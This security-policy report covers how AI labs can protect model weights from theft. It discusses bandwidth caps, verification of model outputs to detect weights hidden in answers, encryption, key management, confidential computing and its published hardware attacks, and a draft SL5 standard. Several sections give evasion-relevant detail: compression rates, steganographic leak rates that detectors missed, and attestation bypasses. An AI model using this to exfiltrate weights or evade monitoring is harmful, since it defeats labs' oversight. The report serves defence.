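The logs that a lab uses to catch a thief can also identify someone who sent a safety document to a regulator, which makes whistleblowers harder to protect. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy non-profit, says California's SB 53 creates whistleblower protections at large AI companies. He also says that OpenAI demanded his private messages in 2025, including those with former OpenAI employees, as part of its lawsuit against Musk, and he considers this intimidation (Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk*). This is one critic's account, but employees who hear such stories may well keep their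 concerns to themselves.

A reporting channel run by someone outside the security team would help. The lab can forbid investigators from trying to identify people who use the channel, and list the authorities that staff may contact without permission. It can also prohibit unauthorised copying of the weights without exception, because a thief might claim to be a whistleblower and hardly any safety complaint requires a copy. Internal documents are harder to handle because they may contain both trade secrets and evidence of wrongdoing. Before the lab acts against an employee for taking them, an independent lawyer could decide what a regulator needs to see.

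## Limiting how fast data can leave

An insider or intruder who gets past every other control still has to move the weights out. They can leave on a physical device or over the data centre's network connection, as Karvonen (2024) points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. An outbound limit restricts the network route by capping how fast data can leave.

### Why size helps the defender

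*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that model weights might be much easier to secure because they are unusually large, so a thief has to send a lot of data. Most secrets, such as passwords or customer lists, are small enough to send in seconds, so no practical upload cap would stop their theft.

A cap also slows a theft that nobody has noticed, which gives the lab more time to detect the intruder. The delay also makes the stolen model less valuable. Foreign developers are perhaps only months behind, so a copy that takes a year to steal is worth much less than one stolen overnight.

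### Where the limit sits and who can change it

The limit should apply to every connection between the machines that hold the weights and everything else, including the lab's own offices. Like the researchers' quotas, it has to count the total across all connections, accounts and sites. If ten data centres each hold a copy of the weights and each may send out 5% of that copy's size in a year, half the weights could leave in that time.

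RAND gives a different example for each of its upper security levels:

| Level | What the limit covers | RAND's example |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | A research interface that runs any code on the weights | 400 KB an hour, or under 1% of the weights' size a year |
| SL4 | All network connections together, with the limit built into hardware | 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | Everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper | 50 GB a month |

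A limit of 50 GB a month would let 30% of a 2 TB model leave in a year, which is looser than the SL4 example. But several people must approve anything that leaves an SL5 network, and RAND expects such transfers to be rare.

No single person should be able to raise the limit. The lab can require two approvals and a day's delay, as it does for other sensitive changes, and make temporary increases expire automatically. It also helps if the people who manage the limit have no access to the weights.

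A software limit is a setting on a network device, so an intruder who takes over that device can change it. A hardware limit, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster, stays in force until somebody physically replaces it, but this also means the lab can't raise it quickly when demand jumps. A reasonable compromise is to set a hardware limit with room for growth and a tighter software limit beneath it. The software limit can be in force within weeks on many systems, while the hardware limit may require changes to the data centre.

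### How long a theft would take

The figures here are illustrative. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs:

| Cap on outgoing data | Full model (2 TB) | At 4 bits per weight (0.5 TB) | Compressed sixteenfold (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
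| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | 116 days |

At 1 Gbit/s, an attacker would finish the theft before most teams could respond. Even at 100 kbit/s, sending out the compressed copy would take slightly less than 122 days, the median time that espionage intrusions in Mandiant's cases went undiscovered.

A lab should therefore calculate its limit from the size of a compressed copy. RAND recommends assuming 4-bit weights, since models still perform decently at 4 bits, and adding a large margin. The assumed size should be at least ten times smaller than the model in memory. RAND also warns that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might be dangerous by itself.

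The margin greatly affects how long the data would take to leave. With the SL4 example of 5% a year, a limit based on the full 2 TB would let out 100 GB a year, so the 125 GB copy would take 15 months. A limit based on 200 GB would let out 10 GB a year, and the same copy would take 12.5 years.

### When ordinary answers add up to a whole model

A public service that produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 2 TB of ordinary answers in about 5.8 days and 125 GB in less than nine hours. A single cap on the whole service can't go below that rate without turning customers away. Under such a cap, an intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in answers to their own accounts.

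In the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reader calculated how long it would take to steal a 0.64 TB model if each conversation leaked 128 bytes. It would take more than 40 years at 10 million conversations a month, but about five months at a billion. The reply conceded that the method assumes the total outflow is similar in size to the weights, and said this was reasonably likely for a lab's most capable model.

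Separate limits for each kind of traffic work better than one for the whole service:

- Text for customers leaves through one gateway, with a cap just above measured demand. Compressing the text first allows a lower cap.
- Logs and administrative traffic have their own, much smaller cap.
- Images, voice and video come from other machines, so that the servers with the language model's weights send only text.
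- The connection for copying a model to another data centre opens only for an approved copy.

### How far a thief could shrink the model

The compressed models that companies run for customers have to work well and quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller the files can be made when such damage is acceptable. They compressed two small open models from Alibaba, rebuilt them and trained them a little further. For the smaller model, the repair used about 0.01% as much data as the original training.

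The table shows the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The original models use 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
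| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as sixteenfold compression, but it is closer to fourteenfold. The small model lost less than two points at that level of compression, while the larger one lost 22 points at elevenfold. They gave the larger model only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show that large models compress badly.

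They also suggest that model weights may be compressible a hundredfold or more, because the compressed weights of a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, stayed numerically close to the originals. They didn't test what the compressed model could still do, so this remains a conjecture.

A frontier model is worth stealing because it is better than the models anyone can download, so a copy compressed until it loses this lead is worth little. A multiple-choice exam may also miss compression damage that matters in long, difficult tasks. For planning, a lab can treat fourfold compression as certain, about fifteenfold as plausible and a hundredfold as unproven.

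The study then estimates how long it would take to steal a model of 1.8 trillion weights by hiding it in answers. The thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data each one receives. The time is the size of the copy divided by the hidden data that leaves each day, which gives:

| What each account receives daily | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
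| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These assumptions are pessimistic. The number of accounts is the most that Brown and colleagues thought could escape notice, and 32-fold compression exceeds anything in their exam results. The comparison between rows is more useful than any single figure. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft about 51 times, more than the compression does. This is a good reason to generate images on separate machines.

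Slowing a theft also achieves little if nobody is monitoring for it. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the lab only a 17% chance of catching the 188-day theft. If better monitoring raised the daily chance to 1%, the lab would have an 85% chance of catching it.

### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the model. One was to train the weights to be harder to compress. On a small model, this made theft take 3–10% longer. At that rate, a theft of 18.5 days would take about 20 at best, a delay hardly worth a training team's time.

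Another defence keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Its designers found a way to undo this for a single layer with little computation. Recovering a whole model looked much harder, but the single-layer result means a lab shouldn't rely on this defence.

They prefer the third, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived a short period of further training, but they didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it. The watermark can't prevent a theft, and it helps afterwards only if the lab can examine the stolen weights, which a foreign intelligence service is very unlikely to allow. If a copy turns up online, though, the mark could show which site leaked it. A lab could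 reasonably add the watermark when it has time to spare, after setting its outbound limits.

### Checking that answers really come from the model

A service has to send out answers, but the lab can check whether they contain anything the model didn't produce. Simple filters look for strange text, so they can miss data that a careful thief hides in sentences that read normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger check.

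A lab can detect data hidden in a model's answers by recording each prompt, answer and seed, and having a separate trusted server replay a random sample. The seed is a starting value from which the model's software derives the numbers it uses to choose each token partly at random. A server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore choose nearly the same tokens. Rounding differences between machines allow more than one choice for only about 2% of tokens. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some tokens, and the replay exposes changes that rounding can't explain.

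For one 30-billion-weight model, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the check would cut an intruder's capacity to hide data to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. Stealing a 1 TB model through a service that sends about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. This estimate assumes the worst case for the defender, in which the thief uses every opening perfectly, but it also assumes that the thief takes a full-size copy. Compressing the model fourteenfold first would shorten the theft to about two weeks, so a lab that relies on the check still needs a low cap on outgoing data.

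Checking an answer for hidden data costs less than generating it, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass. In short conversations, this uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently, so checking every answer might add a fifth to a third to the computing bill. Checking a random sample costs far less. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

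The method works only if the intruder cannot control the checking server, alter the records, predict the sample or choose the seeds. The check cannot catch an answer that leaves without a record.

False alarms are another difficulty. Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. At a million tokens a second, even the lower rate would mean up to 100 false flags a second, so a lab needs a way to combine weak signals before it alerts anyone.

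*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) first tests an alarm that goes off at the first token the earlier method would classify as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every harmless stream of answers and missed the simpler of the two attacks entirely. The earlier method, by design, lets each lab decide how to combine signals, so this tests one way of using it.

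Their own method adds up evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long it runs, as long as the traffic resembles the harmless traffic used to set it up. A new model or new serving software may mean setting it up again. The results depended on what the attacker knew:

- **An attacker who doesn't know the seed.** The method caught every simulated theft on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers.
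- **An attacker who knows the seed.** Such an attacker can change only the tokens where rounding could explain the difference. On one model the method always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On another it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token for all 250 answers.

At a leak of 0.030 bits per token, even a thief who could use every answer from a service that produces a million tokens a second would need about 17 years to steal 2 TB, or about a year for a copy compressed sixteenfold.

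All these tests used open models far smaller than a frontier model, so output verification is still closer to research than to a product. Rinberg and colleagues thank one adviser for lessons from putting the scheme into practice, but they don't name a company that uses it. A lab can prepare with little effort by recording seeds now, because it can't replay old answers without them.

### Cheap and strong, or useless and costly?

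RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on output. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming legitimate use.

Both sides could be right about different systems. A research cluster mostly needs to send out charts, logs and test results. A cap of 100 kbit/s allows about 1 GB of these a day, and the 125 GB copy would take about four months to leave. The public service in the example sends 346 GB a day, so a cap that let it operate would also let out the equivalent of nearly three compressed copies a day. A lab can estimate the time for each of its systems by dividing the size of a compressed model by the system's normal daily outflow. The limit is probably worth having at once on systems where a copy would take months to leave, but it needs to be combined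 with output checks and separate gateways where a copy would take only hours.

Several other conditions matter:

- Larger models favour the limit. If small models become dangerous, RAND warns that the approach may stop working.
- Text favours it, while voice and video work against it.
- Researchers who regularly copy snapshots between sites will find it costly, at least until they can work through restricted interfaces.
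- Delay is worth much more to a lab that can find and remove an intruder within days.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth as part of a set of protections aimed at attackers other than states. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, its systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting up the limits also required the company to learn how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders.

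Anthropic later wrote that the 2025 standard as a whole had proved feasible. This is only weak evidence against the claim that limits always do severe harm, because the company hasn't said how low its caps are or how much work they disrupted.

A lab with little time can copy the approach by measuring the outflow from every system that holds weights in the first week and setting alerts for anything unusual. It can then cap outflow from storage and research systems, where the limit does the most good for the least disruption. It can cap the public service's outflow later, once text, media and administrative traffic have separate paths.

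### What still gets out

A limit on outbound network traffic can't prevent disk theft, which requires physical security, or protect stray copies outside the network boundary. It also doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the ordinary answers that the lab means to send.

Small secrets, such as a training technique, can still leave easily under such a limit. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, even at the 0.030 bits per token that the newer detection method missed. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only that key, so the lab should keep its backup keys off the machines that serve customers.

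## Encryption and confidential computing

Encrypting the weights lets a lab guard a 32-byte key instead of terabytes of data. The lab can secure a key far more thoroughly than a model, although a key is small enough to leave the network without exceeding a limit on outbound data. But a chip can compute with the weights only after they are decrypted.

### Stored, moving and in use

| State of the weights | Whom ordinary encryption stops | Who can still take them |
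|---|---|---|
| Stored on disks and in backups | A thief who takes a disk or copies a backup | Anyone who can obtain the key |
| Moving between machines or sites | An eavesdropper on the line | Anyone who controls the machine at either end |
| In use, in a machine's memory | Nobody | Anyone with full control of the running machine |

RAND requires model weights to be encrypted in storage and in transit from its lowest security level, SL1. SL1 requires keys of at least 128 bits, and SL2 requires 256 bits for stored weights. Even 128-bit keys are impractical to guess, since an attacker who tried a billion billion a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The longer keys are therefore less valuable than SL2's requirement that keys stay in a key management system, which releases them only to users who prove their identity.

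This work is quick because cloud storage services usually include encryption, and encryption uses very little computing power. Asad and Grunseid measured a single processor core encrypting nearly 14 GB a second in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). At that rate, encrypting a 2 TB model takes less than two and a half minutes. Most of the effort goes into finding every program that reads the files and giving each one its own permission.

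Neither layer gives much protection against an intruder on a running machine. Asad and Grunseid point out that the weights are unencrypted in memory while the model runs, so anyone who controls the operating system can read them. A thief with stolen credentials may not need that control, because the storage system decrypts files for anyone who logs in with an authorised user's credentials.

### Who holds the keys

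In a common arrangement, each weight file has its own key, and a master key encrypts all the file keys. A program that needs a file sends the encrypted file key to the key management system, which checks the program's identity and returns the decrypted key. The master key stays in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and never releases them. RAND's SL3 benchmark also calls for keeping keys off any machine that runs less secure software.

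Different people should manage the keys and the storage, because an administrator with both roles could copy an encrypted file and decrypt it outside the lab. Changes to the rules for releasing keys should require two approvals, like other sensitive changes. A machine usually needs the key only when it starts, so routine releases can be automatic, and a request at any other time should trigger an alert.

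How a lab revokes a key depends on what has gone wrong:

- **Somebody misused an account, but the key didn't leak.** The lab withdraws the account's permission, which takes seconds. A machine that already has the key in memory can go on using it until someone restarts the machine.
- **The key itself may have leaked.** The lab creates a new key, encrypts every copy of the weights again and destroys the old key. This does nothing about an encrypted copy that the thief has already taken.

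If each model is encrypted with its own key, a leaked key exposes only one model. Rehearsing a key replacement is also worthwhile, because the first attempt will probably break a forgotten program that depends on the old key.

SL5 bars any way of recovering a lost key, since thieves could also use the recovery system. But a lab that lost its only key would also lose the model. Below SL5, the lab can split a recovery key among five people so that any three can restore it.

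### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing tries to protect weights in use, even from the machine's own administrator. It has four steps:

1. **Isolation.** The processor runs the model's software in a separate virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key the server's operating system never has. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's AI chips have a confidential mode too, but it can't work without one of these processor features, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains.
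2. **Attestation.** The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each AI chip signs with a private key that the company builds into it at the factory and that no software can read.
3. **Key release.** A separate service compares the signed report with a list of approved software and settings. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the isolated environment.
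4. **Decryption and use.** The environment decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted connection. The chip runs the model, and only the answers should come out.

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the AI chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do, while Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that access rules protect the memory instead. Yin and Wang's account is more convincing because they cite a separate analysis of the design, and because it fits their finding that the chip calculates at almost exactly its normal speed. Someone who physically read the memory would therefore find usable weights.

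RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing at SL4. The hardware must resist physical attacks, the key must originate in the isolated environment and never leave it, and the environment must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. NVIDIA's procedure doesn't meet the second condition as written, because the key comes from outside the isolated environment. A lab that uses this procedure has to guard the key service as carefully as the weights.

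Confidential computing could protect model weights in other companies' clouds, where a lab's other controls are weak. If the hardware works as intended, the cloud company's administrators could run the machine without being able to read the weights.

### What remains exposed

The approved software may have flaws. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, notes that attestation proves which code was loaded, "not that the code is correct". If a bug in the approved program lets a customer read its memory, the customer can copy the weights while every signature remains valid. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping the program small and reviewing each update before adding its fingerprint to the approved list.

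A client may also verify one machine through attestation but send its data to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could show the client a genuine server's attestation and divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. If a lab's key service used such a protocol, it could send the key to the attacker's machine.

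Side channels leak information through signals such as timing, power use or radio emissions. For example, a processor might take slightly longer over some values than others, and an attacker who measured this many times could work out the values. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted data. To limit such leaks, NVIDIA restricts precise timers in its confidential mode. RAND's SL5 benchmark goes further and requires the model to take the same time over every calculation, which would probably slow down the quick ones.

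Physical attacks have received the most attention recently. In TEE.fail, published in October 2025, researchers placed a small device between a memory chip and its slot. Intel's and AMD's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can learn from repetitions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a main cause of TEE.fail and an earlier attack, and says fixing it requires changing the processor. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a cheap, simple attack that takes no more than three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

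Three more breaks became public in 2026. The advice in the last column is an inference from how each attack works.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it breaks | What a lab can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Control of the operating system and brief physical access | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's attestation | Guard the machines and release keys only to registered ones |
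| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the server's start-up software | AMD SEV-SNP, including its attestation | Install AMD's update and refuse keys to machines without it |
| Extraction of AMD's root secret (May 2026) | Software only | The first generation of SEV-SNP chips | Refuse keys to those chips |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server and a device in a memory slot | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | Guard the machines |

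The Fabricked attack on AMD chips matters most to a lab that uses another company's cloud, because the cloud company controls the start-up software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and let a dishonest host read the protected memory. AMD has released updates, and it ties each chip's signing key to the chip's software version, which should let a lab recognise machines without the updates. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret behind those signing keys on first-generation chips, so an attacker could probably make an outdated machine look updated.

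DDRop, a physical attack that followed TEE.fail, feeds the processor old encrypted data in place of new, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Guards and locked rooms make these physical attacks harder, as *TEE Anchor* points out, but they don't stop an attacker who buys a similar server. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated machines and used them to run AI workloads without any protection. An attacker could do this on their own server and then request the decryption key from a lab's key service. The service should therefore keep a list of the lab's own machines and refuse all others, even those with valid signatures. Keeping such a list takes little effort, but it doesn't help if the attacker extracts the signing key from a machine on it.

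All of this also depends on the manufacturers being honest and competent. A lab that uses AMD's system has to trust that AMD left no backdoors in its chips and keeps its root keys safe. Outsiders can't easily check NVIDIA's system either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles.

### How ready it is

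In 2024, RAND's experts saw confidential computing as the strategic next step for protecting weights, feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. Since then, the performance overhead of running a model this way has fallen enough that it is no longer a good reason to wait.

| Task | Hardware | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model, well-configured software | NVIDIA B200, up to eight chips | Up to about 3% |
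| Running a model, standard software | One NVIDIA B200 | 35–39% |
| Running a model, before tuning | NVIDIA B300 | 13–27% |
| Training a model | Eight NVIDIA B200s | 10–13% |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid and the B300 figures from Yin and Wang. The losses vary so much because confidential mode barely slows calculations on the AI chip but delays every message between the chip and the main processor. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the software sent the chip about 181 instructions for each step, and confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions into one, confidential mode made the step take only 4% longer.

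Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting, and up to 92% with a short patch. They also cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to 8.4. These results come from single runs, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

For a service that needs the output of 10,000 chips, a lab would have to buy about 310 more to offset a 3% loss and about 3,700 more to offset a 27% loss. A few weeks of software work could therefore spare the lab from buying thousands of chips.

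NVIDIA likewise claims up to 98% of normal performance. It sells the chips, and employees of confidential computing companies wrote both studies, so all of them benefit if the slowdown looks small. Both studies report bad results as well as good ones, which makes them more credible. But Asad and Grunseid state that they measured only the slowdown and did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

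The evidence for training is much weaker. The training test covered eight chips in one machine, but a frontier model trains on thousands of chips across many machines. Asad and Grunseid expect confidential computing to be harder at that scale. On earlier eight-chip systems, NVIDIA removed the encryption between chips to improve performance. Yin and Wang found that on the B300, a customer still can't verify the settings of the switches that connect the chips.

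Labs also use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's TPUs as well as Amazon's and NVIDIA's chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal blog post by elsiejang1, argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip that runs them. When the post was written, TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. A lab could keep its most capable model off the less secure chips, but it would then have less hardware for that model.

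There is little public evidence that labs use confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring it to their production services. They also say that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. None of this shows that any lab already runs its best model that way. Meta uses the technology in WhatsApp's Private Processing, but does so to protect users' data.

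In a survey reported by VentureBeat, 18% of respondents had confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. Of all respondents, 84% had difficulty validating attestation, so a lab should expect to spend much of its own pilot on that problem.

### Chips built for the purpose

Current chips fall short of SL5 in ways that better software can't fully fix. *Security Architecture Overview*, part of a proposed SL5 standard, criticises NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, including the B200 and B300, because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor and because commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. TEE.fail supports both criticisms, since a physical attack on the main processor was enough to break the AI chip's attestation.

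The overview adds that current chips can't prevent what it calls composition attacks, in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to extract data. For instance, one operation might copy weights into working memory, and another might export that memory for debugging.

It suggests two approaches. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that lets the AI chip control its own memory and check the order of its tasks, so the main processor no longer needs to be trusted. The other is to merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. A lab could do this without a chip maker's help, though its software would become more complicated.

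Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical solution, the secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant case. They note that even the best confidential computing depends on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. The module would have no operating system or drivers, only a few fixed commands for running the model. It would keep the weights in a separate store with no path to the outside, and would erase its secrets if it detected tampering.

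The proposed device resembles a hardware security module, and in 2024 RAND called for similar devices for AI. But a hardware security module contains a fairly simple chip, while this one would need something like a full AI processor. Leading firms estimate that resistance to tampering by states would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. They suggest aiming to keep the performance loss below 10%.

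A secure weight module's outputs would still reveal information about the model, so distillation would remain possible. The design is also mainly for running finished models, so unless a similar device could handle training, a thief could try to steal the weights before they reached the module.

### Where each part belongs

The times below are rough estimates, except for the secure weight module.

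| Work | When to start | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt stored and moving weights, and put the keys in a management system | First week | A few weeks |
| Separate key and storage duties, and rehearse replacing a key | First month | Two to three months |
| Confidential computing on other companies' clouds and for the most capable internal model | Pilot now | Six to twelve months |
| Confidential computing for the lab's own public service | After the pilot | A year or more |
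| Confidential computing for large training runs | When tests cover many machines | Unknown |
| Secure weight module | Tell chip makers the requirements now | Several years |

The lab should use confidential computing first in other companies' clouds, where it has the least control over staff and buildings. The contract should require current start-up software and tight control of physical access, since the published attacks exploit weaknesses in both. The most capable internal model is a good second choice because it serves few users, so even a 30% loss of speed is acceptable. But engineers will find it harder to tune, because NVIDIA's detailed performance tools don't work in confidential mode. They can do the tuning on a less valuable model of the same design.

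Work on confidential computing shouldn't delay restricted interfaces or outbound limits, which a lab can build with the chips it already has. An outbound limit enforced outside the protected machine also keeps working if someone breaks the machine's isolation or obtains the decryption key.

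## Measures that take years and must start now

Like the secure weight module, several other defences against states will protect nothing this year, because the lab and its suppliers must first design, build and staff them. They still rank high when a lab sorts slow work by the latest date it can safely start. A lab that wants an isolated data centre in January 2029, and needs 24 months to build it, has to settle the design by January 2027, before anyone knows how much protection its 2029 models will need.

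The table covers five such measures. The lead times are rough estimates, not published figures, and much of the work can overlap.

| Measure | Lead time | Decision that can't wait | What a late start costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre design and siting | 2–3 years | Which halls might one day hold the weights | Rebuilding a working site while its chips stand idle |
| Isolated network | 1–2 years | Which jobs need direct access to the weights | Research tools that fail without the internet |
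| Trusted hardware | 2–4 years | Which security features to demand from chip makers | A wait for the next generation of chips |
| Cleared staff | A year or more | Which roles need the deepest vetting | A finished site that hardly anyone may enter |
| Government help | 1–3 years | What to ask for, and from which agency | Vetting and equipment weaker than a state attacker calls for |

### A draft standard for SL5

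*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that a lab has to plan years in advance. Version 0.1, written for the non-profit SL5 Task Force, is meant to enable labs to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

About 100 specialists from labs, government and data-centre companies took part in the technical work. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. They also list two people from Irregular, one of whom is the lead author of the *AI Security Priorities* survey. Being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The same small group of experts produced much of the writing on SL5, so agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks.

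The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It keeps the catalogue's wording, adds guidance and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue requires an organisation to let only people with a suitable authorisation enter a site unescorted, and the overlay sets that authorisation at the highest of five sensitivity levels for staff. A lab that already follows the catalogue can therefore see exactly what SL5 would add.

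The overlay has 43 controls in ten families:

| Family | Controls | An example from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware caps how fast data can leave the machines with the weights |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | The lab tests a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts list the security features that AI chips must have |
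| System and information integrity | 5 | AI chips near the weights run only signed code |
| Access control | 4 | Outside data waits in a separate area until it passes screening |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Every entrance has two interlocking doors |
| Personnel security | 3 | Every job has one of the five sensitivity levels |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs near the weights |
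| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Program management | 1 | An insider-threat team includes lawyers and HR staff |

The largest change for most labs would be the network. Under the draft, the network for developing and using the protected models has no connection to the outside world. "Weight enclaves" within it hold the few systems that read the weights directly, such as those for training and interpretability research. Each enclave stays inside one facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Engineers have to write, test and sign code elsewhere before running it in an enclave, but they can still run quick experiments on confined machines in the rest of the isolated network.

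The rooms would also need two people with the highest sensitivity level present at all times, and they would have to escort everyone else. Staff could not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks that process the protected models would sit in metal enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Traffic on cables between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device wouldn't expose the traffic.

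The draft is useful for deciding what to start, but a lab can't yet use it as a complete specification. Most of the controls that SL5 needs come from existing government baselines, which a later version is meant to map in detail. The draft gives no figure for the outbound limit, no cost estimate and no lead time for individual measures. For ten of its 43 controls, the guidance is little more than a reference to a separate NIST publication on supply chains. The isolated network also contains no publicly accessible systems, so a lab would have to serve its customers from somewhere else, with weaker protection.

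### What a lab can't easily add later

Computers give off faint radio signals that a nearby attacker can sometimes use to reconstruct data. Shielding works only if the walls, floor and ceiling form a complete enclosure, with protection wherever a pipe or cable passes through. Builders can include this in a new data hall, but adding it to a running one probably means moving the machines out.

A lab shouldn't assume its builder will think of this. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards rarely recommend enough control of such signals except at classified sites. In an analysis described by SecurityWeek, Lava Labs similarly warns that a company can't use its existing data centres as the blueprint for an AI site.

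An enclave's location matters as much as its walls. If enclaves in different buildings can't exchange large amounts of data over a network, nearly all the chips for a training run have to be in one place, with enough electricity to power them. A lab that spreads its power contracts over five medium-sized sites may later find that none of them can hold its next large run.

Chip makers have to include security features before they send the finished design to the factory. A lab that asks later has to wait for the next generation of chips, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers can't gain influence over a manufacturer's plans retroactively. Asking takes little effort compared with that delay. The lab can ask for memory that the server's main processor can't read, encrypted links between chips, and protection against tampering.

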